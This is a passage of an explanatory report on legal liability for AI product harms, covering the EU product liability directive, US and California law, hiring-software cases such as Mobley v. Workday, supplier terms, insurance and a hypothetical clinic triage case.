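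The directive makes manufacturers liable without proof of carelessness. It states that software is a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Products already on the market stay under the previous directive, from 1985, which did not make clear whether software was a product.

The directive covers only some kinds of damage. The table applies its list to harms like those in the case reports, assuming they happened in the EU with new products.

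| Harm | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A burn from a faulty kettle that a chatbot said was safe | Yes |
| A medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |
| Family photos that an agent deleted, with no backup | Yes |
| A rental firm's bookings that an agent deleted | No, because the data were for professional use |
| A lost refund or an overpriced ticket | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A job application rejected because of race | No, because discrimination alone doesn't count |

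People with claims in the last three rows need another law, such as contract or anti-discrimination law.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider foreseeable use and misuse, and the needs of the intended users. A talking bear for small children would therefore have to meet a stricter standard than a general chatbot. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a line saying "AI can make mistakes" would not be a complete defence. But a model isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

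The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive makes this easier. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court presumes a defect if the company doesn't comply, or if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

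### Is a wrong answer a defective product?

The directive also says that information is not a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about an Austrian newspaper whose health column recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the harmful advice was separate from the printed paper.

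A company could argue that a chatbot's medical advice is also information, but the claimant seems to have the better argument if the chatbot was sold to judge symptoms and judged them wrongly. Such a chatbot has failed at its main function. It also produces each answer by running software, whereas a newspaper prints a fixed text, and the directive refers to software causing damage "through its execution". The claimant's argument is weaker against a search tool that accurately displays someone else's bad advice. Courts have not yet decided either question under the new directive.

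### When the fault is in the model

A model is probably a component under the directive, since that term includes intangible items that a manufacturer integrates into a product. If a defective model makes the product defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either the integrator or the model developer. No contract between the two companies can limit that right. Whichever company pays can try to recover some or all of the money from the other.

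The model developer has a defence if the fault comes from the integrator's design or instructions. It would not be liable, for example, if a sound model gave a dangerous answer because the integrator had instructed it never to suggest an ambulance. The integrator has no similar defence when the model is at fault. It also can't avoid liability on the ground that a later update introduced the defect, if it controlled the update, including by authorising a supplier to make it. This gives integrators a financial reason to stay on a fixed model version and test a new one before switching.

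Under one exception, a small company that makes a software component can agree with the integrator that the integrator won't seek repayment from it. The injured person can still sue either company.

### Negligence and consumer protection in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, so most claims rest on state law. In a negligence case, the claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused a loss by that failure. Many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, with exceptions such as negligent misrepresentation, the basis of Moffatt's claim against Air Canada. The Canadian decision in that case doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) suggests that South African courts might reason similarly.

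American product liability law is less settled than the EU's because courts disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, whose chatbot her son had used before his suicide. The judge distinguished defects in the app's design from the ideas its characters expressed. She also let the claims proceed against Google as an alleged component supplier. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether either company was liable.

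Consumer protection law forbids deceptive claims about a product, and regulators can enforce it without waiting for an injury. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. The same year, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals AI summaries of patients' records and advertised a severe hallucination rate below one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that this rate was probably inaccurate, and the company denied wrongdoing. By the rule of three, supporting such a rate would take about 300,000 representative tests without a severe hallucination.

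California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't make the defendant automatically liable. An integrator can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it, or that another company was partly at fault.

Another California law, SB 243, took effect the same day and covers companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing social relationship. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a published procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000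 per violation, whichever is greater. The law doesn't apply to bots used only for customer service, such as the kettle shop's chat.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed broader rules in the AI LEAD Act, a bill they introduced in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue the developers in federal court. Deployers would also be liable in some cases, for instance if they substantially modified a system. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

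### Hiring software and *Mobley v. Workday*

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer can use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares selection rates or scores by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city.

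The law doesn't require a tool to pass the four-fifths rule or any other threshold, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The audit also leaves out age and disability, for which some studies found growing bias in language models. Enforcement has also been weak. The city's agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and reported in December 2025 that they had found at least 17 possible cases.

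Local Law 144 puts most of the duties on employers. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, concerns whether applicants can also sue the software company. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected each time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

Workday argued that it only supplied software and that the employers made the decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the main claims to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. According to the complaint, employers had delegated to Workday's software the traditional hiring task of rejecting some candidates and recommending others. Lin wrote that, by contrast, the maker of a spreadsheet would not be an agent if an employer used the spreadsheet to filter applicants itself.

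In May 2025, Lin let the age claim go forward as a preliminary collective action, which allows other applicants over 40 to join. Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated. Under these rulings, an integrator that sells a hiring tool to an employer may still face claims from applicants the tool rejects. The agency theory would be harder to apply to the developer of a general-purpose model, which is further from the hiring decision.

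### What suppliers' terms add

Contracts impose duties on integrators even where no law does. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid integrators to automate high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment and medicine without human review. They also forbid tailored medical or legal advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review certain outputs, such as those on healthcare or insurance, before they reach consumers. It also requires integrators to disclose that they use AI.

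A supplier can enforce such terms quickly by cutting off access, as OpenAI did with FoloToy, but it usually learns of a breach only after someone complains. A clause requiring human review doesn't ensure that the reviewer will catch errors. The clause may still benefit the supplier, which can blame the integrator for any error the reviewer misses.

The standard terms also limit what the integrator can recover. In 2025, both companies generally capped their liability to business customers at what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. Their promises to cover customers' legal costs mainly concerned copyright and other intellectual property claims, not injuries from wrong answers. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms, but a small integrator usually has to accept the standard ones. Reed Smith reports that business customers increasingly expect AI providers to offer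 indemnities covering transparency rules.

### Insurance and voluntary standards

Insurance may not cover the rest. Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. A narrower one removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion, for professional and directors' liability policies, that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. An integrator has to read its own policy, since two companies with similar products may have very different cover.

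Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI errors. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering one through Lloyd's of London that can pay for claims if a model performs worse than expected, for example if its accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Such a policy depends on an initial measurement of performance, so an integrator that has never tested its product may struggle to buy it or claim on it.

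Voluntary standards mostly concern how a company manages risk. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides this work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. Its 2024 supplement on generative AI lists 12 risks, including false output and the integration of other companies' components. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how a company manages AI. Outside auditors can certify that a company meets these requirements, but the certificate doesn't show how often a particular chatbot is wrong.

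Following a standard can still help in court as evidence of reasonable care. Texas's AI law goes further by giving a defence to a company that finds a violation through internal review, if it substantially complies with NIST's supplement or a similar framework. In the EU, a product that meets officially recognised "harmonised" standards is presumed to comply with the AI Act's corresponding requirements. Meeting ISO/IEC 42001 alone doesn't create that presumption.

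### A clinic's triage assistant

Suppose a software company builds a triage assistant on another company's model and launches it in January 2027, and a clinic in the EU buys it. In March, a patient writes that she has had chest pain since the morning. The assistant replies that this is probably a strained muscle and offers an appointment in three days. She has a heart attack the next day and survives with lasting damage.

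The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet in March 2027, although the patient must already be told that she is dealing with an AI. EU law on medical devices probably applies too, because the software judges a patient's symptoms. From December 2027, the assistant might also count as an emergency triage system, which may qualify as high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. The integrator could argue that the assistant only books routine appointments, but it also affects which patients go to hospital.

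The table shows whom the patient could sue, and compares her position with that of a patient in California.

| Company | Possible claim in the EU | Possible claim in California | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Negligence or breach of contract under national law | Negligence, including medical malpractice | It chose and supervised the product with reasonable care |
| Integrator | Product liability as manufacturer | Negligence, or product liability if the court treats the software as a product | She would have waited even without the reply |
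| Model developer | Product liability as component manufacturer | Negligence, or product liability as component supplier | The integrator's design or instructions caused the error |

If the clinic had put its own name on the assistant, it could also count as a manufacturer under the directive. In California, none of the three companies could defend itself by arguing that the AI had acted autonomously. Another state law, AB 3030, requires clinics to label AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the messages.

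Causation could decide the case in either place, as in the lawsuits over ChatGPT's health advice. The patient would need evidence that she would otherwise have gone to hospital in time and that earlier treatment would have prevented the damage. The EU's presumptions could help her if the technical evidence is complex, but a court would still look at how she behaved after the reply.

Suppose the patient wins €500,000 from the integrator for harm caused by a defect in the model, and the integrator paid the model developer €40,000 in fees over the previous year. If their contract caps the developer's liability at that amount and the cap is valid under national law, the integrator recovers €40,000 and bears the other €460,000, unless it has insurance. If the integrator goes bankrupt before paying her, the patient can still claim from the developer under the directive, because the cap doesn't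 bind her.

### Upstream or downstream?

Companies and legal scholars disagree about how much of this cost should fall on model developers and how much on integrators and deploying organisations. A common principle in the economics of law is to place liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply.

This principle favours making the developer liable for faults that many products share. If 1,000 integrators would each spend $5,000 on a filter for an error that the developer could remove for $1 million, fixing the model saves $4 million. The developer also knows more about how it trained the model and usually has more money to compensate victims. If only integrators were liable, developers could use their standard terms to pass on most of the cost of risky uses while keeping the revenue.

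The case for downstream liability is strongest when the harm depends on the product's users and setting. The clinic's integrator can add a rule that sends every report of chest pain to a nurse. A developer that sells the same model to novelists and tax advisers can't sensibly apply that rule to all of them. If the developer had to pay for every integrator's mistakes, it might raise its prices or forbid medical uses, including those that help patients. Integrators would also have less reason to test their products. An application's own builders could fix many of the defects that Shao and colleagues found, such as retrieving the wrong document.

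*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a paper by Chris Reed and colleagues at Queen Mary University of London, argues for dividing responsibility among the parties involved. It would keep the regulated business that uses the AI, such as a bank, primarily responsible to its regulator, but would also assess developers and integrators on their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. Microsoft funded the paper and has an interest as both a supplier and an integrator, but the argument fits the evidence that errors arise at several points in the supply chain.

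Dividing responsibility by contribution is hard on victims if they have to work out the shares themselves. A patient can't tell whether the model, the search or the system prompt caused a bad reply, and even the companies may disagree. The EU's directive handles this well for injuries, because the patient can claim the full amount from any liable company and leave the companies to divide it among themselves. She still has to show that the product was defective, and to claim from the model developer she has to show that the model itself was defective.

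The directive doesn't help the customer who loses a refund or the applicant who loses an interview. For small financial losses, it makes sense to hold the deploying organisation responsible first, since the customer already deals with that organisation and it can correct the error directly. Discrimination in hiring is harder to address, because an applicant may not know which software the employer used. If *Mobley* establishes that software companies can be liable as agents, applicants could hold a vendor responsible for bias that its software spread across many employers, but they would still have to find out that the software had screened them.
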